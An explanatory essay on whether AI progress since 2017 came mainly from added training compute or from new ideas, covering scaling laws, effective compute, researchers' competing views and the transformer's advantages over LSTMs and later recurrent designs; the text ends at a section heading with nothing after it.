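# Whether frontier AI progress since 2017 came from compute or from ideas

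## What does it mean to credit AI progress to compute or to ideas?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by estimating which words are likely to come next. These programs have improved greatly since 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design that most frontier models (the most capable of their day) now use. By early 2026, the leading systems could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software. Over that period, developers used far more computing power for training. They also changed their methods, including the network design, the choice of training text, and the further training a model gets after learning from that text. Researchers disagree about whether the added computing power or the new methods contributed more to the improvement.

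The answer matters for a common argument about AI risk, which holds that developers get powerful systems by spending more on methods they already have, and so end up with capability that nobody understands. If progress depended on ideas, this argument may be weaker. How much weaker depends on whether those ideas also helped people understand the resulting systems.

### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight, and these adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Frontier models have many billions of them. Developers start with random values. A training program then feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) with the token that follows, and nudges every parameter in the direction that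 would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this across billions or trillions of tokens, which are the model's training data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pretrain the model, using the broad prediction exercise just described, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. All later training is called post-training. Developers may show the model examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer. They may also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the answer. According to the Report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly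 from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger pretraining runs. That shift makes credit harder to divide, because researchers built most of their measuring tools for pretraining.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI, gives a rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six are used to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. So extra compute always means a larger model, more text, or some of each, and the developer has to choose the mixture.

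### Loss and the scaling law

Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text, so lower is better. Certainty about the right token would give a loss of 0, a probability of one in ten gives 2.3, and one in twenty gives 3.0. A fall from 3.0 to 2.3 is like narrowing the choice from twenty equally likely tokens to ten.

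A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that one form fits transformers trained on images, video and mathematics problems as well as text. For compute it reads:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with any amount of compute because text is not fully predictable. Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate it for language. Later fits put it between about 1.7 and 2.0, depending on the text. The rest of the formula is the reducible loss, where A is a constant and α, the scaling exponent, sets how steeply loss falls as compute increases.

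The exponent is small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small modern transformers and fitted an exponent of 0.093. At that value, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. They also fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the recurrent network that led language modelling before the transformer and reads text one step at a time. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute, so a gap of only 0.026 between the exponents makes a large difference at scale.

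These are fits to experimental data, though, and the largest transformer in those experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a law a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a developer cannot determine from a loss forecast whether the model will be able to prove a particular theorem.

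### Putting methods and compute in the same unit

Suppose an established method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method needs only 2.5 × 10²³. The old method needs four times as much compute, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. If a developer uses the new method with the full 10²⁴ FLOP, the effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The result matches what the old method would achieve with four times as much compute, provided the gain is still 4 at that scale.

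The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common unit for improvements because ten extra points on a mathematics test are not equivalent to ten extra points on a knowledge test. Their procedure scores a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement, and then estimates the compute C′ at which the unimproved method would reach the better score. The gain is C′/C.

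In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) explained effective compute by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up to match those of 2018. The older models would get more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, but no other algorithmic improvements. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They described this as the more speculative part of their paper, which seems right because it applies an image-recognition result to all other AI tasks.

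The fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability is called algorithmic progress. The name is a little misleading, because the usual estimates count any gain that does not come from using more compute, so they combine improvements in network design with gains from cleaner training text. A post in *Gradient Updates*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, makes this point and adds that much of the gain may come from better data.

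The size of a compute-equivalent gain also depends on the test, the amount of compute and the old method used for comparison. Davidson and colleagues estimate that further training on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to about 5 times the compute on science and engineering benchmarks, and more than 67 times on mathematics benchmarks. If two methods have different scaling exponents, the gain from switching between them changes with the amount of compute, and the switch is called a scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large transformers with two older methods. The transformers all use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token. The gain from these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer.

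Measures of efficiency can give ideas too much credit or too little. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the large model, so it gives ideas too much credit for the small one's efficiency. Hernandez and Brown note that their measure starts only once some system has a capability, so it leaves out any ideas that first made the capability feasible. They suspect that it misses more progress than it captures.

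### Why the credit does not divide cleanly

Even perfect measurements would leave the problem of how to divide the credit between compute and ideas. The same problem arises on a farm where a field yields 1 tonne of grain, a new seed doubles whatever the field would otherwise yield, and irrigation triples it. The farmer adopts both and harvests 6 tonnes, a gain of 5. Irrigation accounts for 2 tonnes of that gain if it is counted before the seed, and 4 tonnes if it is counted after.

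The seed and the water together add 5 tonnes to the field's harvest, but the credit each one gets depends on which comes first. If the seed comes first, it adds 1 tonne and the water adds 4. If the water comes first, it adds 2 tonnes and the seed adds 3.

| How the credit is counted | New seed | More water |
|---|---|---|
| Seed changed first | 20% | 80% |
| Water changed first | 60% | 40% |
| Average of the two orders | 40% | 60% |
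| Shares of the logarithm of the sixfold rise | 39% | 61% |
| Part of the gain lost if this change alone is undone | 60% | 80% |

The last row adds up to 140% because much of the gain needed both changes, and undoing either one removes that part of the gain.

The gain from more compute depends on the methods used, and the gain from better methods depends on the compute available. If the old values are replaced with the new ones one at a time, the share credited to each cause therefore depends on the order of the replacements. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) handled this by averaging over all the orders, a solution from game theory known as the Shapley value. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for text. Averaging is a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show what would have happened without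 the new methods. The last row of the table does, and it gives a bigger number for both causes.

If a new seed doubles a farm's yield under irrigation but does nothing on dry land, its measured benefit depends on which kind of plot is used for the trial. Scale-dependent improvements in AI are similar. Their benefit varies with the amount of compute, so no single multiplier describes them. Forecasting has a related problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses effective compute to track progress but warns that the inputs to training complement one another, so nobody can safely project performance over many orders of magnitude from growth in only one of them.

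### What "insight" can mean

"Ideas" is a vaguer term than "compute." People who say that progress did or did not need insight may mean any of four things.

One kind of idea is a new way of building or training networks. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past layers of a network, are a plausible example from before the transformer. Another kind is an engineering improvement, which makes the same computation faster or more reliable. FlashAttention, a method for running the transformer's central operation on chips, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so a compute-equivalent gain counted in FLOP does not include these savings.

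Developers must also judge which known method to scale, and how. Kaplan and colleagues advised them to put most of a growing budget into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a recipe known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Neither recommendation required a new kind of network, but it would be odd to call the correction mere spending, since it let developers get more from the same budget. Such judgements are hard because, as Gundlach and colleagues observe, an improvement that depends on scale can look modest in a small trial, so developers have to commit money before they know how well it will work at full scale.

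The last meaning is a scientific explanation. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) tries to provide one by deriving the behaviour of the loss from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law in the amount of preceding text.

Two people can agree on every event since 2017 and still disagree about whether AI progress took insight, if one uses "insight" to mean new concepts and the other uses it to mean judgement.

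### Three kinds of knowledge

Having an idea is also different from understanding its results. Know-how is the ability to produce a capability reliably, whether or not anyone can explain why the method works. Even someone who can explain the method may not know what the trained model computes or what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.

Scaling laws show that developers can have valuable know-how without understanding why it works. Developers have been able to forecast loss from compute since 2020, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason loss follows a power law as unclear. Even if that reason were known, it would explain only an average over a large body of text, and many different behaviours are compatible with the same average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and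 that tests before release do not reliably predict how models perform afterwards.

A plant breeder who crosses two varieties and gets a heavier crop every year has know-how, and the cross may have been an inspired idea. She may still be unable to explain how the genes involved work, or to tell without trying it whether the new plant will poison cattle.

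## Who says that no new insight was needed, and who disagrees?

Some researchers hold that progress since 2017 came from scaling known methods and required no new conceptual insight. People who hold this view often cite a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The essay supports a weaker claim than the one it is known for, and Sutton is now a prominent critic of large language models.

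### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that exploit computation have outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding knowledge of chess is one of the few ways to improve a chess program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and a program that can use it overtakes one built on expert knowledge.

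He drew his examples from several fields. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and researchers in computer vision eventually replaced their hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

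The choice of method still matters, however much computation is available. Sutton named only two classes of method that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. He wrote that progress came when cheap computation arrived "and a means was found to put it to good use", and finding the means takes an idea. Even the vision networks he praised have convolution built in, a design that applies the same small filter across every part of an image. But Sutton also wrote that the only thing that matters in the long run is "the leveraging of computation", so it is easy to see why people read him as saying that any method will work at a large enough scale.

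Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear vindication of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, since people wrote the text. He expects them to reach the limits of that text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into that approach. He admitted he was speculating about why.

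Sutton also said in IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat* that more computing power helps but isn't the central ingredient of intelligence. In 2026 he and a former student, Khurram Javed, were promoting Oak Lab, their new company for systems that never stop learning. He estimated on a Sequoia Capital podcast about the company, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence, though this can only be an impression because there is no unit for measuring intelligence as a whole.

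In *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, the AI news site The Decoder reported Sutton's view that a model which only imitates its training data can't tell which of its new ideas are good. But he accepts that systems that can check their results are capable of true discovery. His examples include AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model. Developers now train frontier models on such checkable tasks, so his objection applies less to them than to pretraining alone. His objection that these models stop learning once training ends still applies.

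### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a stronger claim than Sutton and applies it directly to language models. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held a hypothesis from 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much, and that only a few things do. He recalled listing seven:

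1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective function (the score that training tries to improve) that keeps working at enormous scale;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training doesn't break down.

A developer can buy more compute, data and training time, but the other four items are choices that somebody had to discover. Amodei's own example shows how much they can matter. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and he recalls that doing better on that text didn't carry over well to other tasks. Broad ability began to appear with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. On this account, a developer who had spent a hundred times as much on training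 with the fiction would have ended up with a much less useful model.

It also wasn't obvious which training objective would scale. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, had spent at least ten years trying to get systems to learn by predicting video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he said he was surprised that a simple form of prediction works so well for text. If one of the field's leading researchers was betting on video, choosing text took judgment as well as money.

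Amodei is most fairly read as saying that further cleverness adds little once the seven conditions hold. This means that few ideas were needed, and his list includes several of them. The hypothesis is hard to evaluate as a forecast because Amodei was restating it from memory about nine years later. He dates the document to 2017 but says GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018.

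Amodei extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning, where he says Anthropic sees the same steady gains from longer training that it saw in pretraining. Patel pointed out that there is no public scaling law for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't check the claim as they can for pretraining. He also raised a version of Sutton's objection, that if a model needs billions of dollars of data and specially built practice tasks to learn to use a spreadsheet, developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed it is a real puzzle that models train on trillions of tokens, more than any person reads. He guessed that this probably doesn't matter, because models start from random values and pretraining has to do some of what evolution did for the brain.

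Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more limited claim in 2024. He recalled that around 2011, progress felt constrained mainly by algorithms, and he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. His view changed with the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020, which described a system that improved at many practical tasks simply by getting bigger. (The essayist Gwern Branwen built his "scaling hypothesis" on the same result.) From then on, Karpathy wrote, better algorithms were "a bonus, not a necessity" for progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can match people across most tasks). He added that this might not hold forever.

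His remark is about what the next step needed once developers had a method that scaled. He takes the transformer for granted, so the remark isn't evidence about whether the ideas before 2020 were necessary. A bonus can also be very large if its compute-equivalent gain is high.

### Sutskever's periods

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, in which people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and those from roughly 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said it is now an age of research again, "just with big computers".

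Sutskever thinks scaling took over because it was a safe investment. A company that puts money into research may get nothing, but one that puts more data and compute into pretraining knows it will get a better model. So everyone scaled, until there were more companies than ideas. But the supply of text is finite, and he thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make some difference but doubts it would transform what models can do.

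Sutskever therefore agrees with Amodei and Karpathy about much of the disputed period. He also calls its start an insight, since somebody had to realise that the pretraining recipe was good enough to be worth scaling up. This is insight in the sense of judging which known method to scale. His dates describe what most companies were focusing on rather than what produced the gains. His age of scaling includes the Chinchilla correction of 2022 and o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, which he himself offers as an advance that arguably didn't need the most compute.

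He argues that new research is needed because models generalise much worse than people. He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He argues that models are like the first student, but more extreme, and that more practice problems won't make them like the second.

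Many people took the interview to mean that scaling was finished. Sutskever corrected this on X three days later, according to an update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary and is already chasing it* (2025). He wrote that current methods will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. He has declined to describe his ideas for supplying what is missing. The correction makes his position more plausible but harder to test, because he now also predicts further progress from scaling.

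### LeCun's dissent

LeCun goes further than Sutskever. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence. In the conversation with Manyika, he said that building machines with the intelligence of animals and people still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and that the problem is scientific and can't be solved by scaling up.

LeCun gives three reasons. First, a language model can give every possible next token a probability because the list of tokens is finite. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, so a system that deals with the physical world has to ignore the unpredictable details and predict an abstract summary of the scene. Second, the system needs what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a proposed action. It could then plan by searching for actions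 that lead to a goal. The third reason is cost. Developers pay experts to write example answers for post-training, but users can ask an unlimited range of questions, so the training will always miss some.

LeCun also argues from the quantity of data. Yang (2026) gives the arithmetic in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about 3 bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. So the child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes alone as the model has from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

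The comparison shows that text is a small sample of what there is to learn from, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes are redundant, and children born blind develop human intelligence without any visual data.

Yann LeCun still held this view in 2026. In February he told a summit in India that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, though he granted that they are strong in code, mathematics and law (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). In March, The News reported his remark that models are becoming really good at writing code but that this won't lead to human-level intelligence "at all" (*Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He was still calling language models a dead end in July (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats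 ChatGPT*).

LeCun is arguing about what human-level intelligence will require, so he could be right even if every gain in code and mathematics since 2017 came from scale. Amodei could likewise be right about the future even if progress so far depended on a dozen hard ideas. Like Sutton, LeCun mainly criticizes the "pure" language model. He accepts that a system that generates many answers and picks the best is doing a primitive kind of search. Whether adding such methods counts as scaling or innovation is partly a matter of definition, and Sutskever told Patel that he also finds the line ambiguous.

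Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026), a collection of researchers' remarks, he estimates that about half of his laboratory's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation. But half the effort could produce much more or much less than half the gains. In the same collection, John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, says "it's hard to know what we need."

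Most of these people also have a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic has to persuade investors to pay for compute. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion for research into a different approach, LeCun's has raised $1.03 billion, and Sutton is building Oak Lab. They know the field as well as anyone, but their opinions are much weaker evidence than measurements.

### Three claims to test

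The strongest claim about the past is that no ideas mattered, so the methods available before 2017 would have reached today's capabilities with enough compute and data. None of the people above believes this, although Amodei's wording comes close. The small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against it, since the LSTM improved more slowly with compute than the transformer did.

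A weaker claim is that ideas mattered but were few or easy to find. Amodei's list and Karpathy's remark fit this claim, and so does the view that only the datasets were new. "Few" and "easy to find" need separate evidence, because one idea could account for most of the progress and still have been very hard to find. The ideas were few if a handful of changes account for most of the measured gains. They were probably easy to find if several groups reached the same idea at about the same time, or if one group would soon have found what another missed.

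The last claim is that ideas mattered as much as compute. If that is true, better methods should have multiplied effective compute by about as much as the growth in training compute did, and developers couldn't have matched the gains from those methods just by spending more.

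## What did the transformer change, and was it a conceptual insight?

If any single idea was necessary for progress since 2017, the transformer is the obvious candidate, because most frontier models are built on it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a system for translating sentences. Google's translation system at the time used LSTMs. The transformer changed how information gets from one word of a text to another.

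### From a chain of states to a table of comparisons

An LSTM carries a list of numbers, called its state, along the text. At each token it computes a new state from the old one:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and h_t is the state after the network has read it. The network can't compute the 500th state before the 499th, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. This is a poor fit for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use for training, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. Developers can use more of a GPU's capacity by processing many passages at once, but Vaswani and colleagues noted that memory limits how many fit when the passages are long. The state also has a fixed size, so the network can use a name from the first sentence a page later only if the state still holds it after hundreds of updates.

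Attention replaces the chain with direct comparisons between tokens. The network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and multiplies it by three matrices of learned parameters, which gives three new vectors. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value like the content filed under that entry. The network compares each query with the keys and mixes the values according to how well they match:

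Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values for the whole passage, stacked into matrices, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The phrase "Anna lost her" can serve as an example, with invented vectors of four numbers each. The query for "her" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (2, 1, 1, 0) for "Anna", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "lost" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "her". Multiplying the query's entries by the matching entries of each key and adding the products gives scores of 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 leaves 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total of 11.11 to get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The new vector for "her" mixes the three words' values in those proportions, so it carries information about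 Anna, which helps the network predict what she lost.

The network does the same for every word. A language model must not use later words, because the next word is the answer it is learning to predict, so a mask sets their weights to zero. If the query for "lost" scores 2 against "Anna" and 0 against itself, the full table of weights is:

| Query from | Anna | lost | her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | masked | masked |
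| lost | 73% | 27% | masked |
| her | 67% | 24% | 9% |

No row depends on the result of another, so a GPU can compute them all at once, even for a passage of 1,000 tokens. The network's layers still run one after another, but their number doesn't grow with the length of the text. Computing the rows in parallel speeds up training and prompt processing, but a trained model still generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

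Mixing values by weight ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position. They also ran eight smaller copies of attention, called heads, side by side in each layer, because a single head tends to average together different relations between words. But the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length, so ten times the text needs a hundred times as many. This hardly mattered for single sentences. By the paper's formulas, attention over 50 tokens with vectors of 512 numbers takes about a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer.

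### The case made in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues measured translations with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine's output overlaps with a human translation. One serious rival was GNMT, Google's recurrent system, which had eight LSTM layers to process the sentence and eight to generate the translation, with skip connections, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019). Another rival, ConvS2S, used convolutions and so already processed all positions in parallel. Their results table also includes an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models.

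| System | German BLEU | German training FLOP | French BLEU | French training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The smaller transformer beat the best earlier ensemble at English-to-German translation with about a twenty-third of the compute, after training for 12 hours on eight GPUs. At English-to-French, it scored below every earlier system in the table. The larger transformer's French score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table but 41.0 in its text, and the lower figure would put it behind the best earlier ensemble. Either score beats every earlier single model, and the larger transformer used less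 than a quarter of their training compute.

The compute figures also mix two advantages, needing less arithmetic and making better use of the hardware. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the figures by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and the assumed speed of each chip. If a network leaves half of each chip idle, the estimate still counts the idle half.

"Attention Is All You Need" justifies the transformer mainly on hardware grounds, because the sequential nature of recurrent models "precludes parallelization within training examples". It also argues that attention should make relations between distant words easier to learn. In an LSTM, a signal between two words passes through every step between them, and in ConvS2S the number of operations also grows with the distance, whereas attention connects any two words in one step. The ConvS2S result fits this argument. That system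 was also parallel and used about three times the compute of the smaller transformer on English-to-German translation, but it scored two BLEU points lower.

### What was new about it

Most of the transformer's parts already existed. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translation model in 2014, which let it draw on any word of the source sentence while producing the translation. Residual connections came from image recognition. Ba, Kiros and Hinton had published layer normalisation in 2016. In the same year, Parikh and colleagues used attention without a recurrent network to classify how two sentences relate. The dot-product comparison was also known, except for the division by √d.

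Vaswani and colleagues claimed that their model was the first to turn one sequence into another using self-attention (attention among the words of a single text) with no recurrence or convolution. Nearly everyone else had used attention as an aid to a recurrent network, so the main step was to remove the network and keep the attention. A note in the paper credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing this and Noam Shazeer with the scaled comparison and the multiple heads. It also credits Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants", so there was plenty of trial and error. Some of the choices mattered little. Learned position markers worked about as well as fixed ones, and using one head instead of eight lowered the translation score by 0.9 BLEU.

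This seems enough to call the transformer a conceptual insight, in the sense of a new way to build networks that went against what most of the field assumed. It is harder to say how rare the insight was, because several groups were working on the same problem at about the same time. ByteNet, ConvS2S and the Extended Neural GPU all used convolutions to reduce sequential computation, and only one group arrived at the transformer's solution.

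### Where the LSTM falls behind

The translation tests used short sentences, so they couldn't show how the designs compare on long text. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. They compared the loss at each position in the passage for models with equal numbers of parameters.

Near the start of a passage, the LSTMs predicted as well as the transformers. The LSTMs stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving to the end. Having more of the preceding text usually makes the next word easier to guess, but the LSTMs gained almost nothing from the additional text.

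Because the models had the same data and number of parameters, slow training on GPUs can't explain the gap. The LSTMs made worse use of earlier text, as one would expect if a state of fixed size has to hold everything. The 2017 translation scores therefore barely tested the transformer's most useful property for today's models, its use of long passages.

Changing a transformer's proportions matters little, although replacing it with an LSTM matters a lot. In the same study, Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. This result is one source of the belief that network design doesn't matter much, but it comes only from comparing transformers with each other. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) points out that earlier scaling studies each used a single transformer implementation, so they could not compare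 designs.

### Would another design have served?

The LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues tested were of the old kind, and so was the one behind the efficiency gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Researchers have since found ways to train recurrent networks in parallel. The usual one is to make the update linear in the state:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t

Here a_t and b_t depend on the current token but not on the state. Two consecutive updates therefore combine into one of the same form, h_t = (a_t a_{t−1}) h_{t−2} + (a_t b_{t−1} + b_t). A GPU can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so process 1,024 tokens in 10 rounds. Computer scientists worked out this procedure, the parallel scan, in the 1980s. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, rely on it.

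These networks now compete with transformers at moderate scale. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They compared transformers in the style of Meta's Llama 2 with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, in a version that trains in parallel. xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute they tried, up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. Its recurrent layers need less compute than attention, so the same compute can train a larger network. However, that comparison used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention already takes a lot of compute, and they did not test how well the models perform tasks. Several of the researchers work for NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, and one is Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM. In *Mamba-3* (2026), the developers of a state-space model report that a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored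 2.2 points higher than a transformer on language tasks.

Networks with a linear update cannot compute everything the older LSTM could. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) kept the nonlinear update and still trained in parallel. They treat all the states in a passage as unknowns in one large system of equations and solve it with Newton's method, which is centuries old. The program starts from a guess for every state, measures how far each one is from the value its predecessor would give, corrects them all together with a parallel scan, and repeats. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tried, and the method was up to 665 times faster than computing the states one by one. They used it to train an adapted LSTM of 7 billion parameters whose predictions were about as good as those of a transformer of similar size.

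That is the most direct evidence on the counterfactual, since it comes close to rerunning history with the transformer's rival. The rerun is inexact, though. Danieli and colleagues simplified the LSTM's internal connections to reduce the computation the corrections required, the method needs extra arithmetic, and a few rounds of correction are not guaranteed to be enough for a new design.

Networks without attention still have trouble with copying and recall, for the same reason the old LSTM did. In *Every Attention Matters* (2025), linear attention, a close relative of recurrent layers, did about as well as ordinary attention on most tasks but was worse at retrieving information from the text. Many developers therefore build hybrids, which keep a few attention layers among the recurrent ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six linear layers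 for each full attention layer, though its models had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

The largest controlled comparison comes from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with recurrent layers. They kept almost everything else the same and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. Those are compute-equivalent gains of about 2 on the exam and 1.5 on loss. The hybrid was slightly worse at code after pretraining but caught up in a later stage of training. On a test of long passages, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context length.

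Merrill and colleagues argue that attention and recurrent layers complement each other. Attention can retrieve an exact detail from much earlier in the input, while a recurrent layer is better at keeping track of something that changes many times, such as which cup hides a ball as the cups are swapped. Nvidia and Alibaba's Qwen team have already trained hybrids, but there is no consensus yet that the advantages justify the risk of switching.

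A recurrent translator with attention, like the one from 2014, was also a hybrid. Removing the recurrence helped a great deal in 2017, when LSTMs had to process tokens one at a time, and restoring some of it seems to help now that recurrent layers can run in parallel. This suggests that the 2017 design won partly because it suited the hardware and algorithms of the time.

### A necessary idea, or a way to use compute?

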